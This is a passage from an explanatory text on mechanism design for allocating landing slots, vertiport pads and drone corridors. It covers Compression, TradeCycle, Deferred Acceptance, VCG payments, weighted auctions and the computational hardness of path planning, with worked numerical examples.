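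If A releases both of its vacant slots, B's last flight moves into slot 1, and A gets slot 7 in return, which it cannot use. C's flight moves into B's slot 2, which gives B slot 4 for its other flight. A's flight ends up in slot 5. If A hides slot 1, B has to use its own slot 2 for its last flight. C's flight then moves into A's slot 3, and A gets slot 4 in return. Hiding the slot therefore lets A's flight land one slot earlier and makes the other three flights each land one slot later.

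### Property rights and trading cycles

The last column of the five-slot table shows a different weakness. A and B own slots 1 and 2 between them. If they had traded with each other, B's flight would have landed in slot 1 and A's in slot 2, and both would have done better than under Compression. C would have stayed in slot 3. The same three slots are used either way, so total delay is the same, and the dispute is over who should benefit from the slots that A and B own.

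An allocation is in the core if no group of participants could all do better by trading only what they owned at the start. In most markets the core matters because a dissatisfied group might leave, but airlines cannot set up their own landing schedule. Schummer and Vohra instead base their case for the core on rights that the FAA has already granted. Airlines may rearrange flights within their own slots and propose trades to each other through a separate procedure called Slot Credit Substitution. Because that procedure is cumbersome, airlines might miss trades they are entitled to make. Compression does not make up for this, because it gives airlines no say in whom they trade with.

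Schummer and Vohra's alternative, TradeCycle, adapts Shapley and Scarf's 1974 method for exchanging houses. The software draws an arrow from each flight to the earliest slot it can use. It also draws an arrow from each occupied slot to the flight in it, and from each vacant slot to its owner's earliest flight. If the owner has no flights left to place, the arrow goes to the earliest remaining flight of any airline. Because there are finitely many flights and slots, some of the arrows must form a circle. The software gives every flight in the circle the slot its arrow points to, removes those flights and slots, and draws the arrows again.

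In the example, slot 1 leads to A's flight, which leads to slot 2, which leads to B's flight, which leads back to slot 1. A's flight gets slot 2, B's gets slot 1, and C's keeps slot 3. An airline's vacant slot can go to another airline only as part of a circle that gives one of the first airline's own flights the best slot still available, or after all its flights have their slots. This is roughly why the result is always in the core. TradeCycle shares Compression's limited truthfulness about arrival times and its weakness with cancellations. In another of Schummer and Vohra's examples, an airline moves a flight from slot 6 to slot 5 by hiding a vacant slot.

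### Why full efficiency invites manipulation

Compression and TradeCycle ignore how costly each flight's delay is, so they miss trades in which an airline would accept a delay to one flight to speed up another. To find every such trade, an authority would have to ask airlines for their delay costs. Schummer and Abizada prove that if a rule without payments is Pareto efficient and leaves no airline worse off than it started, airlines can manipulate it through the delay costs they report. The same is true of arrival times and cancellations, and each result holds even if the authority can verify the other two kinds of information.

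The proof for delay costs needs only two airlines and five slots. The flights start in the order B, A, A, A, B, and a slot of delay costs them 1, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The third flight cannot land before slot 2, and the last two cannot land before slot 4. B would like its last flight to take slot 4 from A. In exchange, B can move its first flight back one slot, which lets A's first flight move up, or two slots, which lets A's first two flights move up.

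| B's first flight moves back | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|
| One slot | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Two slots | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

These are the only two outcomes that are Pareto efficient and leave neither airline worse off, so the rule has to pick one of them. They differ in what is given in exchange for the same slot, and each airline can rule out the outcome it likes less.

Whether the rule moves B back two slots or one, one of the airlines can gain by lying about its delay costs. If the rule would move B back two slots, B can report a delay cost of 2 instead of 1 for its first flight. The move then appears to cost B 4 and save it only 3, so the rule must switch to one slot, and B saves 2 instead of 1. If the rule would move B back one slot, A can report a delay cost of 1.50 instead of 4 for its first flight. Gaining one slot for that flight then no longer appears to make up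 for the 3 that A loses elsewhere, so the rule must switch to two slots, and A saves 5 instead of 1.

In a similar example about arrival times, with six slots, an airline can rule out the outcome it dislikes by pretending that one of its flights is delayed or by actually delaying it. Depending on which outcome the rule favours, this raises one airline's savings from 2.5 to 4.5 or the other's from 0.5 to 1.

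For cancellations, Schummer and Abizada construct an exchange that would leave A and B each better off by 1 and C worse off by 1, so someone has to compensate C. A and B each own a vacant slot that makes this possible, and whichever of them compensates C loses 0.90. If the rule chooses A, A can hide its vacant slot. A would then lose more by compensating C than it gains from the exchange, so the rule has to choose B, and A keeps its full gain of 1.

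These results would also hold under a more realistic model of costs, because the examples use a constant cost per slot of delay and any richer model would include such cases. The theorems show that profitable lies exist, but not how often an airline would know enough about its rivals to find one.

### Rules based on Deferred Acceptance

Schummer and Abizada take their results as a partial defence of the FAA's decision not to ask for delay costs. They then look for better rules that use only cancellations and arrival times and let each airline arrange flights within its own slots. Their rules build on Deferred Acceptance, which Gale and Shapley proposed in 1962 for matching students to colleges.

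The authority first fixes a ranking of airlines for every slot. It offers each slot to its owner. An airline keeps one slot for each of its flights, choosing the earliest ones it can use, and rejects the rest. The authority offers a rejected slot to the other airlines in the order of that slot's ranking. An airline that accepts a better slot releases one it was holding, and the authority offers that one in the same way. The allocation becomes final when the offers stop. Each airline then assigns its flights to its slots as it likes.

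A shorter procedure reaches the same result. It goes through the slots from earliest to latest and gives each one to its owner if the owner still has a flight that can use it. Otherwise, the slot goes to the highest-ranked airline that has such a flight.

In the seven-slot example, A gained by hiding slot 1 under Compression. Under the new rule, if A releases slot 1, B's last flight takes it, C's flight takes slot 2, and nobody can use slot 3. C has no flight left for its own slot 4, so that slot goes to whichever of A and B ranks higher. If A hides slot 1, B's last flight takes slot 2, C's takes slot 3, and slot 4 again goes to whichever of A and B ranks higher. Hiding slot 1 therefore delays two other flights without helping A.

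Schummer and Abizada prove that hiding a vacant slot never makes any airline's flight land earlier, even if the airline that hid it later takes the slot back for its own use. When an airline cancels a flight that could still have flown, every remaining flight lands at least as early as before. Airlines therefore have no reason to delay announcing a cancellation.

Operators can still gain by misreporting when their flights can land. Suppose slots 1 and 2 are vacant because their owner cannot use them. Operator A ranks highest for slot 1 and operator B for slot 2, and A owns slot 3. A has a minor flight that can land from slot 1, with a delay cost of 1 per slot, and an urgent flight that can land from slot 2, with a delay cost of 10 per slot. B has one flight, which can use any slot. If both report honestly, A's minor flight gets slot 1, B's flight gets slot 2 and A's urgent flight gets slot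 3, at a cost to A of 10. If A says that its minor flight cannot land before slot 2, B's flight gets slot 1 and A gets slots 2 and 3. A then puts its urgent flight in slot 2 and its minor flight in slot 3, which reduces its cost to 2. B's flight also lands earlier, so this particular lie harms nobody.

Schummer and Abizada prove that no rule can fully prevent airlines from gaining by reporting false arrival times if it fills all usable gaps, divides slots between airlines without using delay costs, and leaves no airline worse off. Under their own rules, an airline that reports a false arrival time cannot move one of its flights up without moving another back. It therefore has to know how its flights' delay costs compare before it can tell whether a lie would help.

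Unlike TradeCycle, the Deferred Acceptance rules do not protect property rights. In the five-slot example, if C ranks above B for slot 1, they give the same result as Compression, and A and B would again have done better by trading only with each other. Schummer and Vohra conjecture that no rule can both guarantee a core outcome and remove the incentive to hide vacant slots.

| Property | Compression | TradeCycle | Deferred Acceptance rules |
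|---|---|---|---|
| A false arrival time cannot help one flight without delaying another of the same airline | Only if airlines order their own flights first | Only if airlines order their own flights first | Yes |
| Hiding a vacant slot never pays | No | No | Yes |
| No group of airlines would do better by trading alone | No | Yes | No |

The case for the Deferred Acceptance rules is stronger if airlines often hold on to slots from cancelled flights, because any slot they don't release in time goes unused. The core protects a fair claim, but it does not reduce delay in the five-slot example. Neither paper measures how often either problem occurs at real airports.

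### Simple lies in two proposed trading rules

Other researchers have proposed rules that let airlines trade slots even when nobody has cancelled. Baek and Balakrishnan's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Reallocation Mechanisms for Airport Landing Slots* examines two of these rules and finds that an airline can profit by lying under either one.

Under scaled airline preferences, each airline reports the delay cost of every flight. The software rescales the reports so that every airline has the same average cost, then searches for the lowest-cost allocation that leaves no airline worse off. The rescaling cancels out any gain from calling every flight urgent, but an airline can still benefit from exaggerating the difference between two flights.

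In Baek and Balakrishnan's example, airline C has two flights with delay costs of 1.1 and 0.9 per slot. If C reports these costs honestly, the software moves the first flight up one slot and the second back one, which saves C 0.2. If C instead reports 1.3 and 0.7, the average is still 1, but the gap between its two reported costs is now wider than the gap between airline B's, which are 1.2 and 0.8. The software then moves C's first flight up two slots and its second back two. At C's true costs, this saves 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, twice as much as honest reporting.

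C needed to know its rivals' costs to choose that lie. Baek and Balakrishnan therefore also used historical flight data to test a simpler strategy, in which an airline exaggerates or understates all its cost differences by a fixed factor. For some factors, the airline did better than it would have by reporting honestly. Whether exaggerating or understating worked better depended on how strictly the rule required each airline's gains and losses in time to balance, and the best factor varied between airlines.

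The other proposal, two-for-two trades, does not require airlines to report their costs. An airline offers to delay one flight to a stated time if another can move up to a stated time, and the software accepts as many offers as possible. Suppose an airline has three flights with delay costs of 100, 99 and 10 per slot, and wants to move the first up by one slot. Delaying the second flight by one slot in exchange would save the airline 1, while delaying the third would save it 90. If rivals' offers fit only the trade worth 1, the airline should offer that trade. If they fit either trade, it should offer only the one worth 90. The software counts the two trades equally, so an airline that offers both and has an even chance of each can expect to save only 45.50. No strategy is therefore best regardless of what rivals offer.

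An airline can do fairly well with a rule of thumb that compares each profitable offer with the others involving the same flights and submits it only if its value is above a chosen percentile. In simulations, this achieved more than 70 percent of the savings of the best possible response, which an airline could find only by knowing every rival's offers. Total costs across airlines can also fall when they all follow the rule. The software maximises the number of trades and ignores their value, so holding back the least valuable offers makes the valuable ones more likely to go through. Two-for-two trades should therefore worry an authority less than the other proposal, although under both an airline still can't safely act without guessing what others will do.

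### What rules without payments can and cannot deliver

Rules without payments can fill vacant slots and leave every airline at least as well off as before. With Deferred Acceptance, they can also make it safe for airlines to report cancellations promptly. But they cannot reliably identify which of two operators needs a slot more.

When several operators want one slot and no one pays for it, each will submit whichever report gives it the best chance of getting the slot, regardless of what the slot is really worth to it. Under a strategyproof rule without payments, an operator's chance of getting the slot therefore cannot depend on its own reported value. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the others, no such rule can achieve an average welfare above 50, which a simple lottery already achieves. Giving the slot to the operator that values it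 most would achieve about 67 with two operators and 91 with ten.

Airlines with several flights can do better by giving up time on one flight to gain it on another, as they do under UDPP. A central optimiser that leaves no airline worse off could save more, but only if it knew every airline's true costs. Schummer and Abizada's theorem applies to that optimiser, so airlines would sometimes gain by misreporting their costs. To get honest reports, an authority has to make airlines give up money or credits when they claim that a flight is urgent.

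## Charging each operator for the delay it causes others

By overstating its delay cost, the surveyor moved up one window in the corridor and gained 1, while the delivery firm lost 2. If the surveyor had had to cover that loss, it would have paid 2 for a move worth 1, and it would have done better to report its true cost. The VCG payment charges every operator for the delay it causes others, so that no false report leaves an operator better off than a true one.

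Dixit, Shakya and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design for Egalitarian and Congestion-aware Airport Slot Allocation* that payments are unavoidable. They cite a 1979 theorem by Roberts, under which the only truthful rules without payments are dictatorial, meaning that they always pick the favourite outcome of one participant chosen in advance. This is a little too strong for airspace, because the theorem lets participants have any preferences over whole allocations. If each operator cares only about its own slot, a queue in a fixed order is also truthful. But the queue can't account for how much each operator values a slot, so the practical conclusion is much the same.

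### Deriving the payment

If the authority paid each operator the total reported value of the other operators' flights, each operator would receive the value of its own flight plus that of everyone else's, which adds up to total welfare. The operator would therefore want the authority to find the best allocation, which the authority can be sure of doing only if the operator reports truthfully.

These payments are expensive. In the corridor, the authority would pay the photographer 10 + 28 = 38, the delivery firm 128 and the surveyor 110. The total is 276, twice the welfare that the corridor produces.

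The authority can take money back without spoiling the incentive, as long as the amount it takes from an operator doesn't depend on that operator's own report. A fixed charge can't change which report is best. The VCG rule takes back the highest total that the others could have reached if the operator had never turned up. The two steps together give

payment = others' best total without the operator − others' total in the chosen allocation.

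| Operator | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen order | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 12 + 29 = 41 | 10 + 28 = 38 | 3 | 97 |
| Delivery firm | 100 + 29 = 129 | 100 + 28 = 128 | 1 | 9 |
| Surveyor | 100 + 10 = 110 | 100 + 10 = 110 | 0 | 28 |

Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, write the same payment in terms of costs, which shows more clearly that it is a charge for delay. The photographer pushes the delivery firm from the first window to the second, which costs the firm 2, and the surveyor from the second to the third, which costs the surveyor 1. The photographer pays the sum of these costs, 3, which doesn't include the 100 that its own flight is worth.

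With these payments, the surveyor no longer gains by lying. It still gets the second window by reporting a delay cost of 3, but the others' total falls from 110 to 108, so it pays 2. Its utility is 29 − 2 = 27, compared with 28 if it reports truthfully. The delivery firm loses much more from its bigger lie, a reported value of 200 and a delay cost of 100. It wins the first window but pays 129 − 48 = 81 for a window worth 12 to it, so its utility is −69 instead of 9.

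### Why no lie can pay

The proof takes only a few lines. Write *w*(*a*) for what allocation *a* is truly worth to one operator after deviation cost, *R*(*a*) for the total that the other operators report for it, and *M* for the best total the others could reach without this operator. If the authority chooses allocation *a*, the operator's utility is

*w*(*a*) + *R*(*a*) − *M*.

The operator can't influence *M*, which depends only on the other operators' reports, so it wants the authority to choose the allocation with the largest *w*(*a*) + *R*(*a*). The authority maximises the operator's reported worth plus *R*(*a*). If the operator reports truthfully, the two sums are the same and the authority picks the best allocation for it, so lying can't increase its utility. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

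An operator's payment is never negative, because the others could have received the same allocation without it. The authority therefore never needs outside money. An operator's utility is never negative either. It equals the best total welfare with the operator minus the best without it, and the first is at least as large because the authority could always leave the operator on the ground. For the photographer, the difference is 138 − 41 = 97. Both results assume that operators start with no slots. Payments can be negative when operators already own slots and expect to be paid for giving them up.

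The same mechanism also works by giving each operator its own price list. The authority can calculate an operator's price for each window using only its rivals' reports, then assign the operator the window with the highest value to it minus the price.

| Operator | Price of window 1 | Price of window 2 | Price of window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery firm | 81 | 1 | 0 |
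| Surveyor | 82 | 2 | 0 |

The surveyor's net gain would be −52, 27 or 28 from the first, second or third window, so it gets the third. Since it can't change the prices it faces, a false report could only get it a worse window. VCG payments can be hard to defend in public because, as the table shows, two operators can face very different prices for the same window. The photographer pays 3 for the first window, while the surveyor would have to pay 82. The surveyor's price is higher because it would displace the photographer, who would lose a great deal, whereas the photographer displaces only operators who lose little.

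Chakrabarti and Dixit list two conditions for the guarantee. The authority must find the exact best allocation, and it must choose from a set of allocations that doesn't depend on the reports. Their planner, which divides airspace into separate zones for each aircraft, approximates the best allocation in three stages because the exact problem is too hard to solve directly, so they call the planner "incentive-aware rather than strategyproof". The second condition causes problems at vertiports.

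### The vertiport auction

Su and colleagues adapt the VCG payment to air taxis in an auction that runs in short rounds. Fleet operators submit their menus of routes and bids at the start of each round. A service provider then computes the allocation and payments and applies them in the next round.

An allocation is feasible if it gives each aircraft at most one item from its menu and never exceeds any vertiport's limits on arrivals, departures or parking. The number of aircraft parked at a vertiport is the previous number plus arrivals minus departures.

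Among feasible allocations, the provider chooses the one with the highest score:

score = sum of (operator's weight × its bids on the routes it receives) − λ × total crowding cost.

The crowding cost depends on how many aircraft are parked at each vertiport at each moment, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Each additional aircraft must add at least as much to the cost as the one before. Suppose one parked aircraft costs 1 per time step, two cost 3 and three cost 6, with λ and all weights equal to 1. An air taxi that leaves a vertiport where it was alone and joins two others elsewhere lowers the cost by 1 at the first vertiport and raises it by 3 at the second. Even if the move doesn't affect any other flight, its operator still pays the difference of 2 per time step. The proof treats the crowding cost as one more participant whose preferences everyone knows, so the mechanism remains truthful.

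The ordinary VCG payment compares the allocation with one in which the operator is absent. At a vertiport this comparison is awkward, because the operator's aircraft is already standing on a pad, and leaving the operator out of the auction doesn't make the aircraft disappear. Su and colleagues keep the aircraft in the calculation and set all its bids to zero, which they call pseudo-bids. The payment becomes

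payment = (1 / weight) × (others' best score when the operator bids zero − others' score in the chosen allocation),

where both scores include the crowding cost.

For example, suppose two vertiports, North and South, have one pad each, crowding is ignored, and both operators have a weight of 1. Air taxi X is at North and air taxi Y, which belongs to a different operator, is at South. Flying to South is worth 40 to X's operator, and staying is worth nothing. Staying is worth 60 to Y's operator, and flying to North is worth 5. Both aircraft stay, because that is worth 60 in total and exchanging places is worth only 45. To calculate Y's payment, the provider sets Y's bids to zero. The best allocation is then the exchange, which is worth 40 to X's operator. Y's operator therefore pays 40 to keep the pad, and its utility is 20.

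Su and colleagues prove that, with these payments, truthful bidding is best for each operator whatever the others bid, no truthful operator has negative utility, and the allocation maximises the score. The proof is the same as for the corridor, but with weights added. An operator's utility multiplied by its weight equals the total score minus an amount that its own bids can't change.

However, the theorem covers only the bids and takes the menus as given. If Y's operator lists only the option of staying, the provider can't move Y even when all the operator's bids are zero. X is then stuck at North in both calculations, and Y's operator pays nothing and keeps 60 instead of 20. Leaving a route off the menu changes which allocations are possible, so the second of Chakrabarti and Dixit's conditions no longer holds. A regulator could probably fix this by requiring operators to list a route to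 a reserve pad for every parked aircraft, so the provider can always work out what the occupied pad is worth to others.

Guaranteeing non-negative utility also does little to protect an operator that already has a pad. If staying were worth only 15 to Y's operator, the exchange would win by 45 to 15. Y would fly to North, leaving its operator with 5 and no compensation for the 15 it gave up.

### Computing the vertiport allocation

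A direct search would need a yes-or-no variable for every route on every menu. Su and colleagues reduce the number of variables by treating the problem as a flow of aircraft through a network. The network has a point for each vertiport at each time step, and links between these points. The arrival limit caps the flow on landing links, and the departure limit caps it on take-off links. Each parking place is a separate link from one time step to the next, with a negative weight equal to the crowding that one more aircraft adds. Each route is a link from its origin at the departure time to its destination at the arrival time, with the weighted bid as its value. The best allocation is the flow with the highest total.

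In general, the best flow might send half an aircraft along one route and half along another. Su and colleagues show that once every aircraft has a departure time, the constraints have a property called total unimodularity, which guarantees that the best flow uses only whole aircraft. The software therefore needs yes-or-no variables only for departure times. An aircraft with twelve routes and three different departure times needs three of these variables instead of twelve.

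Optimising the remaining choices can still take a long time on a large network, and the provider has to solve the problem again for each operator to set the payments, so 50 operators require 51 optimisations per round. Su and colleagues leave numerical results to a follow-up paper, so their paper doesn't show how large a network the method can handle within one round. *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) simulates 20 air taxis requesting routes between seven vertiports in Northern California within ten minutes, but its operators trade in credits under a different mechanism.

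### Favouring small or new operators

The authority may want newcomers to win more often than their bids alone would allow. Suppose the surveyor is new to the corridor and the authority gives it a weight of 3, so each unit it reports counts three times. With the surveyor last, the score is 100 + 10 + 3 × 28 = 194. With the surveyor second and the delivery firm last, the score is 100 + 8 + 3 × 29 = 195, so the surveyor moves ahead of the delivery firm.

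The move reduces the delivery firm's worth by 2. If the surveyor had to pay all of that, its utility would be 29 − 2 = 27, less than the 28 it could have had in the third window. It would therefore report a delay cost of 0.50 to stay there, and the mechanism would no longer be truthful. If the charge is divided by the surveyor's weight, the surveyor pays 2/3, its utility is 28.33, and it has no reason to understate its cost. Because the authority counts the surveyor's gains three times, the surveyor's interests match the authority's only if it pays a third of the losses it causes others.

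The preference lowers unweighted welfare from 138 to 137. It also raises the photographer's payment from 3 to 5, because the photographer now delays a flight that carries more weight. The surveyor no longer pays for the full harm it causes.

Any weights preserve truthfulness if the authority fixes them before it sees the bids, but they don't necessarily help small operators. Su and colleagues suggest weighting each operator by the logarithm of its number of aircraft, to keep large fleets from monopolising the vertiports. But the logarithm rises with fleet size, so each unit bid by an operator with 100 aircraft would count 6.6 times as much as a unit bid by an operator with two. An operator with a single aircraft would have a weight of zero, so its bids would have no effect on the allocation and calculating its payment would require dividing by zero. To favour small operators more than equal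 weights would, the weight has to fall as the fleet grows, which gives a large operator a reason to register as several small ones.

### The Indian slot mechanism

Dixit and colleagues use the same kind of weighted auction to allocate seasonal airport slots. Each slot lets a flight use a particular quarter of an hour on a given day of the week for six months. Under the usual industry rule, an airline that uses a slot at least 80 percent of the time keeps it for the next season, which encourages airlines to fly just to keep their slots. After cancelling its service from London to Tashkent, British Mediterranean Airways flew an empty aircraft six days a week for almost six months to keep the slot. If an airline had to pay every season for the harm its slot caused others, keeping a slot it didn't need would be expensive.

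In the Indian mechanism, the weights depend on the city at the other end of the flight. They combine two measures, one that is higher for cities that score low on a social progress index and one that is higher for cities with large populations. The weights are meant to give flights to remote cities a better chance against more profitable flights between big cities. The score also includes a penalty for each flight above 80 percent of a slot's capacity.

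The computation is easier than for vertiports because each flight needs only one slot at one airport. Dixit and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear program, which allows fractions of flights, always has a best solution that uses only whole flights. They also show that the number of steps grows only moderately with the number of flights and slots, however large the bids are. The proof doesn't cover the rule that an aircraft needs time on the ground between its arrival and its departure. They say truthfulness still holds with that rule added, but they have only experimental evidence that the computation stays fast.

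Tests of the mechanism used schedules from five days in January 2020, averaging 867 flights a day at Delhi and 220 at Chennai. The table shows the increase in the mechanism's own score for different times of day and crowding penalties.

| Compared with | Delhi | Chennai |
|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation | 27–43% | 24–40% |
| Model following the international airline industry's guidelines | 6–11% | 5–22% |

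The mechanism was bound to score highest in this comparison, because it maximises the score and the alternatives don't. The size of the gain is informative only if the slot values are realistic, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Airlines don't publish what a slot is worth to them, so Dixit and colleagues used revenue. A flight with 194 seats, 90 percent of them full, at an average fare of 3,000 rupees counts as 523,800 rupees. For slots in which the flight doesn't operate, they drew a value at random from the revenues of flights that do. The optimiser could then move flights to slots for which they had drawn high values. Some of the measured gain probably comes from these random draws, and an airport couldn't expect to see that part in practice.

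The weights may not help remote cities much either. In the experiments, the formula gave population a share of 80 percent and the progress measure 20 percent. Suppose only two flights compete, one from the largest and most advanced city and one from the smallest and poorest. The large city's flight gets a weight of about 0.8 and the small city's about 0.2. Each rupee bid for the small city's flight counts a quarter as much as a rupee bid for the large city's, which is the opposite of what the weights are meant to achieve. Dixit and colleagues found that flights to big cities paid more on average, which left flights of all types with similar gains. But because the weights depended so heavily on population, this is weak evidence that they produced that result. A policymaker who wanted to favour remote cities would have to give the progress measure most of the share.

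The mechanism can also give operators a reason to misreport, because it treats each flight as a separate participant, while airlines own many flights. Suppose one company owned both the delivery flight and the survey flight in the corridor. Pricing each flight separately, the authority would charge the delivery flight 1 for delaying the survey flight, so the company would pay for delaying its own flight. It could avoid the charge by reporting that a delay to the survey flight would do no harm. Both flights would keep their windows, and the company would save 1. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating one payment for each operator's whole fleet.

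### Does money favour the rich?

Some of Seuken and colleagues' interviewees objected that auctions favour wealthy operators. This objection applies to welfare as well as to the payments, because welfare adds up what operators would pay for their flights, which depends on their means as well as their need. If a clinic can spend only 20 on delivering a medicine and a wedding photographer's client will spend 100, the mechanism puts the photographer first, even if most people would have put the medicine first. A regulator can handle some such cases by giving medical flights priority outside the auction, as it does for police and rescue flights.

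For ordinary commercial flights, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because a rich operator's flights aren't necessarily valuable. The delivery firm may well be the largest company in the corridor, but getting its parcel through in the first window is worth only 12. It could afford the price of 81 but would lose 69 by paying it. A company with thousands of low-value deliveries faces the same calculation for each one.

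This reply assumes that the operator bids only for what the flight earns. A large firm might also gain from driving a competitor away. Suppose the delivery firm would gain another 100 from taking the first window, because the photographer would give up and leave it the local market. The firm would then report 112, pay 81 and have a utility of 31, compared with 9 before. Truthful reporting can't prevent this, because the firm does value the window at 112, even though most of that value comes from weaker competition, for which customers will pay more. Dixit and colleagues mention a proposal by Ball and colleagues to combine VCG payments with limits on which bids the authority accepts, so that no airline gains too much market power.

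The reply also depends on operators being able to pay what their flights are worth. Suppose the photographer has only 2 in cash and can't borrow. The first window costs 3, so the photographer has to take the second, which costs 1, and welfare falls from 138 to 60. A business with a booking worth 100 could usually find the money, but a volunteer group might not. The proof of truthfulness doesn't cover operators with a spending limit, who may have to understate their values to be sure they can pay.

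Free allocation can also favour the rich. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate from 2020 that British Airways held 51 percent of take-off and landing capacity at London Heathrow, worth £742 million. Under the 80 percent rule, it keeps those slots from season to season without paying the airport for the right to them, and newcomers find it very hard to get in. Auctions have to be compared with this system, and adding a weight for newcomers would make them still more favourable to newcomers.

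### Giving the money back

The authority doesn't need the revenue to make the mechanism work, so it could return the money to operators and leave smaller ones better off. Dividing the money equally seems safer than refunding each operator's own payment, which would cancel the charge. In the corridor, the payments add up to 4, so each operator would get 1.33.

But equal shares give the surveyor a new reason to lie. If it reports a delay cost of 1.90, it stays in the third window and still pays nothing. The other two now appear to harm it more, so the photographer pays 3.90 instead of 3 and the delivery firm pays 1.90 instead of 1. The total rises to 5.80, and the surveyor's share rises by 0.60 to 1.93 at the others' expense.

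To preserve truthfulness, an operator's refund must not depend on its own report, so the authority could recalculate the auction without that operator and give it a third of the resulting revenue. The auction would raise 1 without the photographer, 1 without the delivery firm and 2 without the surveyor, so the refunds are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. The surveyor receives a net 0.67 for accepting the last window. But the refunds add up to only 1.33, so 2.67 is left over.

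Any such scheme will generally leave some money over. Dixit and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Green and Laffont that no mechanism can guarantee maximum welfare, truthful reporting and payments that add up to exactly zero. The authority has to give up one of the three or let some of the money leave the group of operators. Letting money leave is often acceptable. It could go to residents under the flight paths, who submit no bids, or towards airport facilities, as Dixit and colleagues suggest.

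Equal shares may also do little harm when there are many operators. The surveyor received a third of the 1.80 that its lie added to the others' payments, but with 1,000 operators it would have received a thousandth. Having many operators doesn't help if the authority shares the money out by number of flights and one airline has half of them, because that airline would receive half of anything it added to its rivals' bills.

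### The New York plan of 2008

In April and May 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed auctioning slots at LaGuardia, John F. Kennedy and Newark airports, and in August it announced that it would auction two slots at Newark. Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether this was legal. On 30 September, GAO concluded in *Federal Aviation Administration--Authority to Auction Airport Arrival and Departure Slots* (2008) that the FAA had no authority to auction slots and therefore none to keep and spend the proceeds.

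The FAA went ahead anyway with its *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport* (2008), published on 10 October. Airlines would have kept most of their slots. The FAA planned to auction a limited number each year and spend the money on reducing congestion. Several parties challenged the rule in court and asked for a stay, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at New York Laguardia Airport* (2009). The federal appeals court in Washington acted on 8 December, the day before the rule was due to take effect, and Aviation Airport Development Law's *It Is Official the FAA Rescinds Slot Auction Rule* (2009) reports that the court put the auctions at all three airports on hold. The FAA proposed withdrawing the LaGuardia rule in May 2009 and did so that October in its *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport* (2009).

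The plan therefore failed before any auction could show whether airlines would bid truthfully or whether small ones would lose out. Airlines can still pay each other for slots. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) reports that when Spirit Airlines went bankrupt in 2026, JetBlue won 22 of its LaGuardia slots at auction with a bid of $58.5 million. That is about $2.7 million per slot. But a private sale like this doesn't charge JetBlue for the delay its flights will cause other airlines.

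## Keeping reports truthful when the best allocation cannot be computed

VCG payments make truthful reporting the best choice only if the authority finds the allocation with the highest reported welfare. Finding it is easy in the corridor, and would be even with thousands of windows, because each flight needs only one. A drone crossing open airspace is in a different place at every moment, and moving it out of one conflict can put it into another. The best set of paths for many drones may take too long to find, and if the authority settles for a good set instead, the proof that truthful reporting is best no longer applies.

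### Why the best set of paths is hard to find

Computer scientists study this problem as multi-agent path finding. Time is divided into equal steps, and in each step an aircraft either waits or moves to a neighbouring point in a network. Two aircraft may not be at the same point at once or swap places along a link. Finding the paths with the lowest total flight time is NP-hard, which means that a method that was always fast would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Finding the allocation with the highest welfare is at least as hard, because minimizing total flight time is the special case in which all flights have the same high value and the same cost per step.

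*Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Multi-Agent Path Finding on 2D Grids* (Geft, 2023) proves hardness by encoding a logic puzzle as a routing problem. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Each condition requires either that at least one of certain variables be true or that at least one be false. Each variable becomes a north–south corridor one cell wide. An "at least one true" condition becomes a southbound aircraft, and an "at least one false" condition becomes a northbound one. An aircraft's shortest paths all run through the corridors of the variables in its condition. Aircraft can't pass each other head-on, so each corridor must carry traffic in only one direction if no aircraft is to be delayed. Southbound corridors stand for true variables and northbound ones for false variables, so all the aircraft can take a shortest path exactly when the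 puzzle has a solution. With 50 corridors, there are more than a quadrillion ways to choose the directions.

An authority may therefore be unable to tell, in the time it has, even whether every operator could have one of its shortest paths. Geft's *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-hard on a map as simple as separate lines that meet at one central point, although in that model aircraft stay at their goals and continue to block them. If any aircraft can serve any destination, software can find the fastest plan quickly by treating the aircraft as a flow through a network, but the problem becomes NP-hard when they are split into two teams and are interchangeable only within each team.

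Head-on traffic causes much of the difficulty. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, therefore recommends highways and elevated intersections that keep opposing traffic apart. Geft finds that if aircraft may move in only two of the four compass directions, software can quickly find a plan that gives everyone a shortest path, if such a plan exists. One-way lanes at different heights might make plans easier to compute and the airspace safer. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many ordinary days may be easy. But planning times can differ greatly between cases that look alike, so the authority can't count on finishing before take-off.

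### How a good allocation can reward lying

Suppose the corridor authority uses a quick rule that goes through the windows in order and gives each one to the remaining operator that reports valuing it most. If everyone is honest, the photographer gets the first window, the surveyor gets the second because its value of 29 is higher than the delivery firm's 10, and the delivery firm gets the third. Welfare is 137, only 1 below the best possible. The authority then applies the VCG formula to the quick rule's results with and without each operator.

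The surveyor pays 110 − 108 = 2 and has a utility of 27. If it reports a value of only 9, the delivery firm gets the second window, and the surveyor gets the third for free, with a utility of 28. The delivery firm can also gain by misreporting. If it reports honestly, it gets the third window for free, with a utility of 8. If it reports a value of 60 and a delay cost of 20, it gets the second window for 1, with a utility of 9.

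Either lie raises welfare to 138. Nisan and Ronen (2011) explain why in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. Even when the software fails to find the best allocation, VCG payments tie an operator's utility to the sum of its own flight's true value and the values the others report. An operator can therefore gain from a lie only if the lie leads the software to an allocation with a higher total.

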